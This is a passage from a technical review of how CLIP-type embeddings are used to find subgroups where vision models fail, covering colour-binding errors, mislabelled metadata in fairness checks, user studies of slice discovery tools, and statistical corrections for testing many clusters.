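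Suppose a detector works well on one or two people but misses some in groups of six. A search for "six people" may return groups of many sizes, and the detector's accuracy on them will be an average over all those sizes. For object detection there is a simple alternative, because the dataset already contains a box around each object. Counting the boxes is more reliable than asking CLIP, as long as the annotators were consistent. (They weren't with the bananas in the VibE session.)

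### Which colour belongs to which object

If a photograph shows a red tin beside a blue bottle, CLIP has trouble telling the correct caption from one that swaps the two colours, because both captions contain the same words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues described this in 2022 as bag-of-words behaviour, meaning that the encoder responds to which words are present and much less to how they are arranged. Sammani and colleagues explain that contrastive training seldom penalises this. A batch of web captions rarely contains two with the same words in different arrangements, so recognising the words is usually enough to find the right caption.

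Delisle and Perona tested this more carefully than earlier studies, which usually paired images of different scenes, so an encoder could succeed without detecting the intended difference. They generated 80 realistic scenes and 1,776 altered versions, each with a single change, and checked every pair by hand. In *CompoSET*, an encoder passes if both correct image-caption pairs score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time, because the two correct pairs rank highest in 4 of the 24 possible orders.

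The encoders passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the time when one object changed colour, but 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% of the time when two objects swapped colours. They could often detect that a new colour had appeared, but hardly ever which object a colour belonged to.

The scores below 16.7% could mean that the encoders are blind to the arrangement. This is a simpler explanation than Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong arrangement. Suppose the first caption has a cosine of 0.31 with both images and the second has 0.30 with both. The encoder then picks the first caption for both images and fails the test every time, although it has no preference for wrong answers. An encoder that is blind to the arrangement would score close to 0%, not 16.7%. Delisle and Perona report a fixed preference of this kind in an older test of spatial words. Choosing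 between "on" and "under", CLIP was right for 92.2% of the images where "on" was correct and 22.3% of those where "under" was.

The exception was DreamLIP, which passed 18.6% of the colour exchanges. It trains on detailed captions written by a multimodal model and matches each image with several short parts of its caption. NegCLIP, which trains on captions with swapped phrases, scored only 7.0% on the whole benchmark, perhaps because its training changes only the text.

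BLIP may have less trouble than CLIP recognising the parts of a scene jointly, but the evidence is mixed. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how well models recognise the parts separately and jointly. At the third level of complexity, OpenCLIP scored 41.3 separately and 28.8 jointly, and SigLIP 2 scored 33.7 and 18.9. BLIP scored slightly higher jointly (44.2) than separately (39.6) at that level, but lower jointly (29.1) than separately (34.0) at the fourth.

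If a pedestrian detector fails on people in black trousers and white shirts, a text search for them may also return people in white trousers and black shirts. The developer would see mediocre accuracy on what looks like a coherent group of people in black and white, and might conclude that the combination of colours caused the errors.

*Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) divides each image into a grid of crops and matches them with parts of the caption. On its development set, this raised CLIP's score for colours from 1.2% to as much as 57.4%, because a crop that contains only the bottle leaves little doubt about which object the colour belongs to. The score for quantities fell from 3.5% to about 2%, perhaps because no single crop contains all the objects to be counted. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*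 (2026) applies a similar method to SigLIP 2 and reports that splitting the captions with a standard grammar tool works about as well as using hand-made annotations.

### Different images with nearly the same vector

The failures so far mainly concern the match between images and words, but CLIP's image encoder can also lose visible differences, which can affect developers who only cluster images. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for "CLIP-blind" pairs, which are image pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in the image-only encoder DINOv2. One pair shows a dog facing left and a dog facing right. The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about the differences in such pairs, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly.

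They sorted the differences into nine kinds, including direction, viewpoint, number and whether a particular feature is present. Then they tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs of each kind, asking each model to match two images with two short descriptions. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two kinds, colour and the state of an object. No model matched more than 4 of the 15 pairs that differed in direction.

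Delisle and Perona repeated this test with newer encoders and their stricter scoring rule. The table also gives the results for their own scenes. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time in both columns.

| Encoder | CLIP-blind pairs | Scenes with one change |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| SigLIP, largest version tested | 28.9% | 13.5% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version tested | 31.1% | 13.9% |
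| MetaCLIP 2 | 17.0% | 8.9% |

SigLIP 2 is better than the original CLIP but hardly better than SigLIP, and it still fails on more than two-thirds of the CLIP-blind pairs. The researchers selected these pairs because CLIP embeds the two images in each pair almost identically, so the scores don't measure how common such pairs are in an ordinary dataset.

The scenes in *CompoSET* give some idea of what this means for clustering. Two images that differed in one respect had an average CLIP cosine of 0.986, compared with 0.609 for unrelated scenes. By the formula for vectors of length 1, the squared distances are

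2 − 2 × 0.986 = 0.028 and 2 − 2 × 0.609 = 0.782.

The single change therefore accounts for about 4% of the squared distance between unrelated scenes. This is reasonable for a general measure of similarity, since only 8% of the pixels changed on average. But if the model being debugged fails whenever that one thing changes, k-means will almost always put its failures and successes in the same cluster.

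No method can separate two identical vectors, but one that uses the model's errors might separate two that are very close if the small difference points the same way in many images. An SVM can detect a weak but consistent direction that k-means would miss. One could also cluster with DINOv2, which separates these pairs by design, and use CLIP only to name the groups.

Captions may not reveal the lost detail either. *Eyes Wide Shut?* also tested LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two multimodal models that use a CLIP encoder. Their scores on the nine kinds of difference correlated with CLIP's, with coefficients above 0.7. A developer who clusters images with CLIP and describes the clusters with such a model may therefore miss the same details in both steps.

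### When the failure is a small part of the picture

An embedding of a whole photograph may barely reflect the one object that a detector missed. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore embeds each correct detection, false alarm and missed object separately.

An object's surroundings can also explain an error. In one example from Yan and colleagues, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car, and a wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar. They therefore take one region around the detection and another twice its size. They cut three slightly different crops from each region, embed them with BLIP-2's image encoder, average the three embeddings for each region and join the two averages into one vector. They then reduce the vectors for the errors to ten dimensions and look for dense clusters.

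For the car detector, the tool produced 13 groups, including groups of errors at airports and errors involving buses. In a group with motorcycles, only 12% of the objects the detector labeled as cars were cars. Six engineers who tried the tool generally found the groups useful, though it missed some groups. One engineer, examining a person detector, noticed that the map had a dense patch of images with horses that the algorithm had not marked as a group.

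Embedding objects separately takes more computation. The car detector's 1,147 detections required 6,882 crops. To explain the detector's 395 errors, a multimodal model answered at least four fixed questions about each one. A language model could then generate up to ten more questions per error, or 3,950 in total. The same limit would allow 28,740 for the person detector's 2,874 errors.

Doubling the box around a very small object may still show too little of the scene, and *VISLIX* reports that this led to inconsistent groups. The multimodal model also tended to describe a tiny detection as if it filled much of the picture. In one group of false chair detections, the explanation attributed the errors to fabric and wigs, but the real cause was probably the small size of the detections.

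Other tools leave out small objects. *VLSlice* (2023) describes a tool that embeds crops around annotated objects but discards those smaller than 64 by 64 pixels. This is understandable because tiny crops give an encoder little detail, but it hides any weakness that mainly affects distant pedestrians. A developer should at least measure the debugged model's accuracy on the discarded objects as a group, which requires only the sizes of their boxes.

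*Demonstration of VCR* (Xu, Dhanani and colleagues, 2024) uses segments that follow an object's outline instead of rectangular crops. The tool divides each image with Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), gives every segment a CLIP-type embedding and groups the embeddings with k-means. It treats each cluster as a visual concept, such as "person" or "pavement", and assigns it the closest label from a list.

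The tool then builds a table with a row for each object that the detector should have found or reported. The columns record how many segments of each concept overlap the object's box, along with the box's size, shape and number of overlapping neighbours. A search program looks for combinations of values that go with low accuracy. One such combination is three "person" segments, no "car" segment and three to five overlapping boxes.

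This table can represent "no car" as a zero, so it avoids CLIP's trouble with negation. Counts are less reliable, because SAM may divide one person into a head, a shirt and trousers. Xu and colleagues also warn that some clusters mix different things and some labels are wrong, so their tool lets users rename and merge concepts. With 100 concepts, there are also 161,700 possible sets of three, and some will show low accuracy by chance unless the program requires each set to cover enough objects.

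*SAM 3* (2025) presents a newer model that may make this easier. It takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in the image, with about twice the accuracy of earlier systems. Each segment would then have a name from the start, but someone would have to supply the phrases.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong labels

Developers can also use CLIP to fill in missing metadata, for example by comparing each pedestrian's image with "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person". Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues measured how accurate such labels are in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*. They used portraits from CelebA and pedestrians from the driving simulator CARLA, street scenes in Cityscapes, and views from trains and trams in RailSem19. The table gives the share of correct labels when they used several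 phrases for each attribute.

| Attribute | CelebA | CARLA | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99% | 71% | 92% | 89% |
| Age group | 86% | 59% | 65% | 68% |
| Shirt colour | – | 45% | 78% | 66% |
| Trouser colour | – | 17% | 48% | 50% |

CLIP did much worse on pedestrians than on portraits. The CARLA simulator's artificial look may explain some of the difference between CLIP's results on CARLA and on real streets, but those results aren't directly comparable. CARLA supplied the correct labels for 19,090 pedestrians, whereas two people judged whether CLIP's labels were plausible for 60 pedestrians from Cityscapes and 63 from RailSem19. Those two samples also excluded anyone who appeared small in the picture.

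CLIP did very badly on trouser colour in CARLA, where always answering "blue" would have been right about 38% of the time. Its labels for trousers and shirts had a correlation of 0.90, and Gannamaneni and colleagues suspect that the labels mostly reflected the dominant colour in the image. This looks like the binding problem again, and it would directly affect someone debugging a pedestrian detector.

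High accuracy can also be misleading when the attribute is rare. CLIP's hat labels on CelebA were 96% accurate, but only 56% of the faces it labelled as wearing a hat had one. Fewer than 5% of all the faces had hats, so a small error rate on the faces without hats was enough to make 44% of the group wrong.

These errors dilute the subgroup. Let π be the share of the "hat" group that really wears hats, and let e₁ and e₀ be the debugged model's error rates with and without hats. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, the measured error rate is

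π·e₁ + (1 − π)·e₀.

Suppose a face model fails on 30% of faces with hats and 5% of faces without them. If hats are as common as they are in CelebA, the model's overall error rate is 6.2%. The last row of the table uses the purity that Gannamaneni and colleagues found with a single pair of phrases, one for wearing a hat and one for not wearing a hat.

| Share of the "hat" group with hats | Measured error rate | Points above the overall rate |
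|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.0% | 23.8 |
| 56% | 19.0% | 12.8 |
| 35% | 13.8% | 7.5 |

If the developer sets the threshold for an error slice at ten points, the group in the last row no longer qualifies, because too many of its faces have no hat. The model still performs just as badly on faces with hats.

The developer can check by hand how many images in the group fit the label, then solve the formula for an estimate of e₁. This works only if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, which is often doubtful. If CLIP labels headscarves as hats and the model also fails on headscarves, the measured rate will be less diluted than the formula predicts.

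Comparing a phrase with its negation can produce even worse labels. Given one phrase for having a goatee and one for not having one, CLIP labelled 37% of the faces with goatees and 46% of the faces without goatees as having one. Using several varied phrases reduced the false labels considerably, but CLIP still found only 30% of the goatees.

### Sex, skin tone and makeup

Wrong labels are especially a problem in fairness checks. In the VibE session on faces, the engineer searched for "dark skin tone" and "pale skin tone", found no significant difference in how well the model reconstructed the two groups, and concluded that the model was fair across skin tones. But in the study by Gannamaneni and colleagues, at most 11% of the CelebA faces that CLIP labelled pale had that label in the dataset, and with several phrases the share fell to 7%.

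If ν is the share of the other group that belongs there, the measured difference between the groups is (π + ν − 1) times the real one. With π = 0.07 and ν = 0.98, a real difference of 25 points would appear as 1.25 points. VibE's search may have done better, because it selects the closest matches instead of labelling every face. People also disagree about who counts as pale, so some of CLIP's apparent mistakes may be matters of opinion. Still, finding no difference is weak evidence of fairness until someone has checked who is in the groups. Better phrases might not be enough, because even a classifier trained on the correct labels couldn't separate pale faces cleanly in CLIP's embeddings.

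*VibE* reports that a search for "makeup" in CelebA returned mostly women, and one engineer remarked that the bias reflected the data. That may be true, since even a perfect search would return mostly women if most of the people wearing makeup in the dataset are women. CLIP may also add its own bias by ranking women without makeup above men with it, because web captions tend to connect makeup with women. *VibE* doesn't give the counts needed to distinguish between these explanations.

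Either way, the attribute and the social group are mixed together. Suppose a model fails on 10% of men and 5% of women, and makeup has no effect. The "makeup" group is 95% women, and the remaining images are 40% women. The error rates are then

makeup: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 10% = 5.25%

remaining images: 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 10% = 8%.

Makeup appears to help the model. If makeup actually raised the error rate by three points for everyone in the first group, the two rates would be 8.25% and 8%, and a real weakness would be very hard to see.

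The same mixing can affect a comparison of men and women. The engineer in the VibE session found that the model reconstructed men's faces significantly worse and suggested that CelebA's larger number of women might explain it. CLIP identifies sex almost perfectly in these portraits, so dilution is unlikely to be the problem. But the engineer had also found that hats and glasses made reconstruction worse. If men in the dataset wear them more often, the accessories may explain part of the difference.

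Clusters can also reflect such associations. On the engineer's map of the CLIP embeddings, the faces changed gradually from male to female in one direction and from lighter to darker skin in the other. Clusters made from this map will therefore tend to differ in sex and skin tone, even if the debugged model's errors have another cause. It is unclear how much newer encoders differ in this respect. *CompoSET* deliberately leaves out changes of sex, age and ethnicity, so SigLIP 2's results on it don't help answer this question.

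To separate the effect of makeup from that of sex, the developer can compare women with and without makeup, and do the same for men. If the search returns only a few men with makeup, the developer will have to find more by hand or limit the conclusion to women.

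## Does a coherent subgroup lead people to the right conclusion?

The fruit cluster from the *VibE* session with the object detector had a clear theme, and a search for "fruit in market" matched 77 of its 109 images. But the engineer blamed the labels rather than the fruit itself, because the annotators had drawn boxes around individual pieces of fruit in some cases and around whole piles in others.

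The engineer then looked for the same fault elsewhere. A neighbouring cluster of flowers in markets and parks also had inconsistent boxes, while high-scoring clusters often showed a single animal or aeroplane. This suggests that the problem affects groups of identical objects of any kind. A developer who had relied only on the cluster's name might have collected more photographs of fruit, which wouldn't help while annotators kept boxing it both ways.

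The worst cluster in the session on faces had an even clearer theme, since most of its images showed the same woman in different headscarves. But it is weak evidence about headscarves in general, because the images share a face and perhaps the lighting and camera angle, so dozens of them count for little more than one case. The engineer's wider searches for hats and glasses are better evidence, and they also found significantly worse results. To confirm the explanation, the engineer looked at several of the worst results, including a red hat that the model had turned into red hair. These images illustrate the failure but don't show how often the model reconstructs a hat correctly.

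Two engineers can also draw different conclusions from the same data. In the session on 3D objects, one engineer blamed the model's errors on plant containers with holes. The other, who had more experience with the model, noticed that it had seen a toy car with a bunny on top only from below, and concluded that it needs input images from certain angles. Each engineer found only one of these explanations, though both may be right.

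Six engineers from one company took part, two for each task, and each explored the data for 15 to 20 minutes. All of them found the tool valuable and said they were confident using it. However, the study had no control group working with ordinary tools, and nobody compared the engineers' conclusions with a known answer, so we don't know how often such conclusions are right. This matters because engineers interviewed earlier for the same paper seldom tested a hypothesis before changing the model or collecting data.

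### A controlled study with 15 participants

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people's hypotheses were correct. They trained a model to recognise objects in COCO's photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they used only images that contained the object, so every error was a miss. They took four slices per object from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four random sets of missed images, which made 60 slices in all.

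Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source each came from. The screen showed a slice's 20 top-ranked images, with red borders around the misses. Participants had also seen 40 random photographs of the same object for context. For each slice, they described one kind of image on which the model did badly, marked the images that fitted the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

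To test a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by their similarity to the description. They then checked the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched it. They tested only the 136 hypotheses for which they found at least 15 such images. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object.

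| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Standard error (points) | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |

Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the testable hypotheses it led to were wrong. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was not statistically significant. People who looked at a random handful of mistakes still named a real weakness about a third of the time, so both results should be judged against that baseline. Domino used CLIP's embeddings and PlaneSpot used the model's own features, but their clustering methods also differ, so we can't tell from the study how much of Domino's success came from CLIP.

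Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot equally coherent, as measured by how many images fitted their descriptions, but hypotheses based on Domino's slices were correct more often. Across the slices from both methods, the number of fitting images had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06) or with the size of the accuracy gap (0.08). Hypotheses whose descriptions fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all testable hypotheses from the two methods. With about 85 hypotheses, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.06 correlation is roughly −0.15 to 0.27, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

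People often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. The real agreement may be lower, because Johnson and colleagues counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two judges thought they were. For 22 of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent, only one judge thought so.

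Some of this disagreement may come from slices with several themes. In a pilot study with free-form answers, one participant described a slice as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. In the main study, participants were told to choose a single theme. Different answers can be useful, since a team can test each one.

The participants were students looking at everyday scenes, and a radiologist might interpret a slice of X-rays better. Unlike the engineers using *VibE*, the students couldn't search for more images, though several said they would have liked to. The study therefore measures what people conclude from a slice alone.

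### The check relied on CLIP too

Johnson and colleagues found that CLIP's choice of images affected the results. The model they were testing recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. It also did better on the top-ranked images of aeroplanes, trains and giraffes, though by a smaller margin, and did worse on those of skis. CLIP probably ranks clear, unobstructed views first, and these are easy for most models. They therefore compared the images for each hypothesis with the 100 top-ranked images of the object, so that both samples would have a similar bias.

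When they compared the images with all photographs of the object instead, only 37% of the hypotheses from all three sources were correct, down from 51%. In a third version, they kept this comparison but ranked images by how much better they fitted the description than the object's name alone, which raised the figure to 68%. In a small trial with five hypotheses, this ranking found more images that truly fitted (75% against 48%), but the model was also less accurate on those images (30% against 47%), so the ranking may exaggerate weaknesses.

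Depending on the version, the share of correct hypotheses was between 53% and 89% for Domino, 41% and 67% for PlaneSpot, and 20% and 48% for random errors. The three ranked in the same order in every version, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

Using CLIP may also have favoured Domino. Domino's slices are regions of CLIP's embedding space, and the check used images from the same test set Domino had searched. A description of a Domino slice could therefore have retrieved some of the failures it was based on.

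### Why an accurate description can be wrong about the model

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of giraffes, and a model misses the giraffe in 170 of them (17%). People appear in 200 of the photographs, and the model misses the giraffe in 36 of those (18%). A slice discovery method that favours errors might gather 20 of these 36 misses into one slice, so that every image in it shows a giraffe with people and the model is wrong on all of them. The model's error rate on photographs with people is only one percentage point above its average, but a viewer of this slice would naturally conclude that people in the picture cause the errors.

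The error rate for a theme depends on three quantities:

P(error | theme) = P(theme | error) × P(error) / P(theme).

In the example, people appear in 21.2% of all misses and 20% of all photographs, and the overall error rate is 17%. The error rate on photographs with people is therefore 0.212 × 0.17 / 0.20, or 18%. Someone viewing the slice can't estimate P(theme | error), because the slice contains only selected misses. They also have no information about P(theme) unless the method shows ordinary photographs of giraffes too.

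Johnson and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection, also present in the earlier example of zebras with people, explains many of the wrong hypotheses. Making the slice more coherent doesn't correct the selection. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and introduces a separate tool, SemSlicer, to test them. SemSlicer is meant to find every example that fits a stated criterion, whether or not the model handled it correctly.

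### The worst of 50 clusters

Clusters made without using the errors can also mislead, because the developer usually looks at the worst one first. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% on every kind of image, and a developer divides 2,000 images into 50 clusters of 40. Each cluster will have four errors on average, but some will have more by chance. For any one cluster, the probability of at least eight errors (a rate of 20% or more) is

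Σ C(40, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(40−k), summed from k = 8 to 40,

which is about 0.042. The probability that at least one of the 50 clusters reaches eight is 1 − (1 − 0.042)^50, or 88%. On average, the worst cluster will have an error rate of about 22%, more than twice the true rate. It will probably have a recognisable theme as well, because CLIP's clusters often do, whatever the errors in them.

*Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the general formula. If a developer runs m independent tests, each with a probability α of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is

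1 − (1 − α)^m.

With the usual α of 0.05 and 50 tests, this is 92%.

Chance also exaggerates the overall spread between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the observed variance between groups is too high on average by the mean of the groups' sampling variances:

E[observed variance] = true variance + (1/K) Σ_k σ_k²,

where K is the number of groups and σ_k is the standard error of group k's score. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people with a true accuracy of 80% in every group. By the formula, the observed accuracies should vary with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, although the true variation is zero.

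Ordinary confidence intervals did not reveal the problem. Lum and colleagues computed them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and records how much the result changes. In 1,000 simulations where the true variance was zero, none of the ordinary 95% intervals included zero, while their corrected intervals included it 99.7% of the time. They also warn against leaving out small groups, since this can hide the people who most need the check.

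In statistics, double dipping means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it, as *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains. Clustering can make the problem worse. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) simulates data from a single normal distribution, splits them into clusters, and tests whether the clusters differ. The tests often find a difference that exists only because the clustering algorithm put low values in one cluster and high values in another.

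The same applies to error rates if the clustering uses the errors, as it does in Domino and PlaneSpot. K-means on CLIP embeddings doesn't have this problem, but choosing the worst cluster afterwards is still a selection. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper about audits of language models, accepts the use of methods such as Domino to find candidates if the validation is separate from the search.

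### How to check a hypothesis

The developer should first write down the hypothesis, the smallest accuracy gap that would matter, and a rule for which images count. "Small tennis rackets" is too vague, because two people may disagree about what is small. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the picture, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. The people who applied such rules didn't know whether the model had been right about each image, so this couldn't influence their decisions.

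Next, the developer collects images that fit the description but weren't used to find the slice. The simplest way is to set aside half of the held-out data at the start. The sample has to include counterexamples, images that fit the description but that the model handled correctly. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should actively look for these, because most existing tools retrieve examples similar to those that prompted the hypothesis. For comparison, the developer also needs images of the same object that don't fit the description.

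Labelling a random sample avoids CLIP's bias toward clear views but can take a lot of work. If one giraffe photograph in ten shows feeding, the developer has to look at about 1,000 photographs to find 100 examples. A CLIP search is quicker, and the developer can reduce its bias by using several phrasings and checking some lower-ranked images.

The third step is to estimate the gap and its uncertainty. If the error rates are p₁ among n₁ fitting images and p₀ among n₀ others, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is

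(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ).

Suppose the model misses the giraffe in 30 of 100 feeding scenes and in 36 of 300 other photographs. The gap of 18 points, with an interval from about 8 to 28, is good evidence of a weakness. But if the developer had decided beforehand that only a gap of ten points or more mattered, the result would leave some doubt. With only 40 feeding scenes and the same error rates, the interval would widen to about 3 to 33.

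Finally, the developer corrects for the number of subgroups examined using the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. For five hypotheses, each test uses 0.01 instead of 0.05, which corresponds to a 99% interval. The interval for the feeding scenes would then run from about 5 to 31 points.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, where Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm at all. It uses P values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. The developer sorts the m P values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position k for which

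P_(k) ≤ k · q / m,

where q is the acceptable share of false alarms. All findings up to that position count. With P values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30 and a q of 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three findings pass. Bonferroni would accept only the one at 0.001.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares these two methods with α-investing, which tests slices in sequence. α-investing starts with a budget for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. It can benefit from testing the slices most likely to have a real problem first.

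Every correction makes real weaknesses easier to miss, as *Context-Aware Testing* points out. With 50 clusters of 40 images and a normal error rate of 10%, a Bonferroni correction would require at least 12 errors in a cluster to report it. A cluster with a true error rate of 25% would be missed more than 70% of the time. Fresh data make this tradeoff much easier. If the developer tests only one hypothesis on 100 new images, 16 errors are enough for significance at the usual 5% level, and a kind of image with a true error rate of 25% will reach that threshold about 99% of the time.

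A developer who tests hypotheses on new images needs to correct only for those hypotheses, not for every cluster seen during the search. Without new images, the correction has to cover every cluster the developer looked at, plus any others they would have reported if the results had been striking. It also has to cover the extra comparisons that come from trying several numbers of clusters or changing a search threshold.

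### Testing for a trend

Zhang and colleagues use a different check in GH-ESD, their method for object detection and segmentation. A vision-language model scores how well each object or error region fits a hypothesis, from 0 to 1. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. The test leaves out scores below 0.5, where most matches are doubtful.

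In the paper's examples, dumpsters that look like trucks and suitcases that won't close passed the trend test. "Very distant cars" sounded plausible but failed, because the errors showed no consistent trend. There were too few examples of cars largely hidden by trees to decide. The trend test improved the F1 score by an average of 3.7% compared with a fixed threshold on the error rate. F1 combines the share of reported slices that were real with the share of real slices that the method found.

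The standard version of the test sorts the objects by score, slides a window along them and keeps the steepest slope it finds. Windows can contain as few as five objects, and the steepest of many slopes can be high by chance, just like the worst of 50 clusters. A version based on rank correlation, which also requires statistical significance, did about as well (F1 of 0.78 against 0.77), and its results remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so it seems safer. With either version, a hypothesis that came from the same images still needs to be tested on fresh data.

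### What overlapping confidence intervals show

*VibE* gives each subgroup's average score with a 95% bootstrap interval. Its interface reports a significant difference if two intervals don't overlap; otherwise, the difference may be due to chance. This rule is reasonable as long as nobody takes an overlap as proof that the groups are the same.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, give a counterexample. The intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives P = 0.03. The averages are 3 and 12, with standard errors of 1 and 4. The standard error of their difference is

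√(1² + 4²) = 4.12,

so the difference of 9 is 2.18 standard errors. Looking for a gap between the intervals in effect adds the two standard errors, which gives 5 and makes the test too strict.

When two groups have equal standard errors, the difference between them must be 41% larger for their 95% confidence intervals not to overlap than for it to reach P = 0.05. The extra difference needed is much smaller when a developer compares a cluster with a very large dataset, because the dataset's standard error is close to zero.

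If the intervals don't overlap, P is below 0.05, and if one interval contains the other group's average, P is above 0.05. Both rules depend on the assumptions behind the intervals, including that the developer didn't choose the groups because of their results. If the developer picked the worst of 50 clusters, a gap between the intervals is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

A P value above 0.05 doesn't show that two groups are equal. Fisher (2026), in *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, writes that researchers still often assume it does, and recommends reporting the size of the difference with its error. For a fairness check, "a gap of 2 points, with an interval from −6 to 10" is more informative than "no significant difference" because it shows that the gap could still be 8 points.

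In the session with the fruit photographs, the most convincing result was that the detector scored significantly lower on the cluster's 77 market scenes than on its other 32 images. However, the same cluster had suggested the hypothesis, and the comparison doesn't test whether the labels caused the lower score. To test that, annotators could redraw the boxes in a new sample of market scenes using a single rule, and the developer could then retrain the detector and score it again.

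## Is it better to describe the images first and group them afterwards?

Domino, the SVM method and most of the other tools described so far group the images first and then look for words to describe each group. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) call this "slice-then-tag" in *HiBug2*. The alternative, "tag-then-slice", gives every image descriptive tags and then groups the images by their tags. Each tag is a possible value of an attribute, such as "day" or "night" for lighting.

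The main argument for tagging first is that nobody has to guess what the images in a group have in common, because they share a tag such as "night". A "night" group also includes the night images that the model being debugged got right, so the accuracy measured on the group isn't distorted as it was for the photographs of zebras with people. Both advantages depend on the tags being correct, and on a person or program having included lighting among the things to tag.

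### Shared tags and distance in CLIP's space

In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) give evidence that distance in an embedding space can be a poor guide to shared meaning. They took pairs of CelebA portraits, counted the labelled attributes each pair shared, and measured the distance between their CLIP embeddings. Pairs that shared at least five attributes were further apart than two random portraits 34% of the time, where 50% would mean that shared attributes made no difference. For pairs that shared at least seven, the figure was 25%. On a collection of bird photographs with 312 attributes, it was 12% for pairs that shared at least 24.

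Shared tags bring images closer together, but not reliably. The average distances were around 9, which is impossible for vectors of length 1, so the test used unnormalized embeddings and its figures don't carry over exactly to cosine similarity. CLIP also represents things that CelebA doesn't label, such as the background, and these can put two portraits far apart.

Rezaei and colleagues also looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen portraits. On average, about four tags appeared in at least 60% of the neighbours. When they selected portraits by their tags instead, they found 50 that shared between seven and eight tags with the starting portrait. This difference is expected, because the second search maximised the number of shared tags. But it illustrates a problem for developers whose model fails on a particular combination of attributes, since the nearest neighbours of one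 failure will include many images without that combination.

### Combinations that matter together

PRIME starts with the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), a network that lists the things it recognises in a picture. For each class, it discards rare tags, which leaves about 100, and tries every combination of up to four. A set of tags S counts as a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

n(S) ≥ s,

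A(S) ≤ A(class) − a,

A(S without t) ≥ A(S) + b, for every tag t in S.

Here n(S) is the number of images with all the tags in S, and A is the debugged model's accuracy. The last condition removes unnecessary tags. Dropping any tag must raise accuracy by at least ten points for a pair and at least five for a set of three.

One failure mode was a black ape hanging from a branch. On images that the search hadn't used, the classifier correctly classified 69% to 73% of apes with any one of the tags "black", "hang" and "branch", 55% to 56% with any two, and 41% with all three. A method that examined one keyword at a time would have found a much milder weakness.

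On 88,400 animal photographs, PRIME found 132 failure modes in under five minutes. Accuracy in each was at least 30 points lower than in its class as a whole, and about 86% still had a drop of at least 25 points on new images. The groups with three tags had an average drop of 26.8 points on new images, so part of the original drop was probably due to chance, as with the worst of 50 clusters.

Rezaei and colleagues then compared PRIME's descriptions with Domino's, using CLIP to measure how well the words fitted the images. PRIME did better on average similarity, on how consistent the similarity was within a group, and on AUROC, which measured whether a description fitted the group better than it fitted other images of the same class. AUROC is the fairest of these measures, because PRIME always includes the class name in its descriptions, which raises the average similarity without distinguishing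 the group from the rest of the class. Domino's phrases for groups of foxes included "a photo of the titanic sinking". PRIME's tags for foxes included "zoo" and "white", and accuracy on foxes with both tags was 35%, compared with 82% for all foxes. The cause is still somewhat uncertain, because "white" could refer to the fox or to something behind it.

### HiBug, and what BLIP does in it

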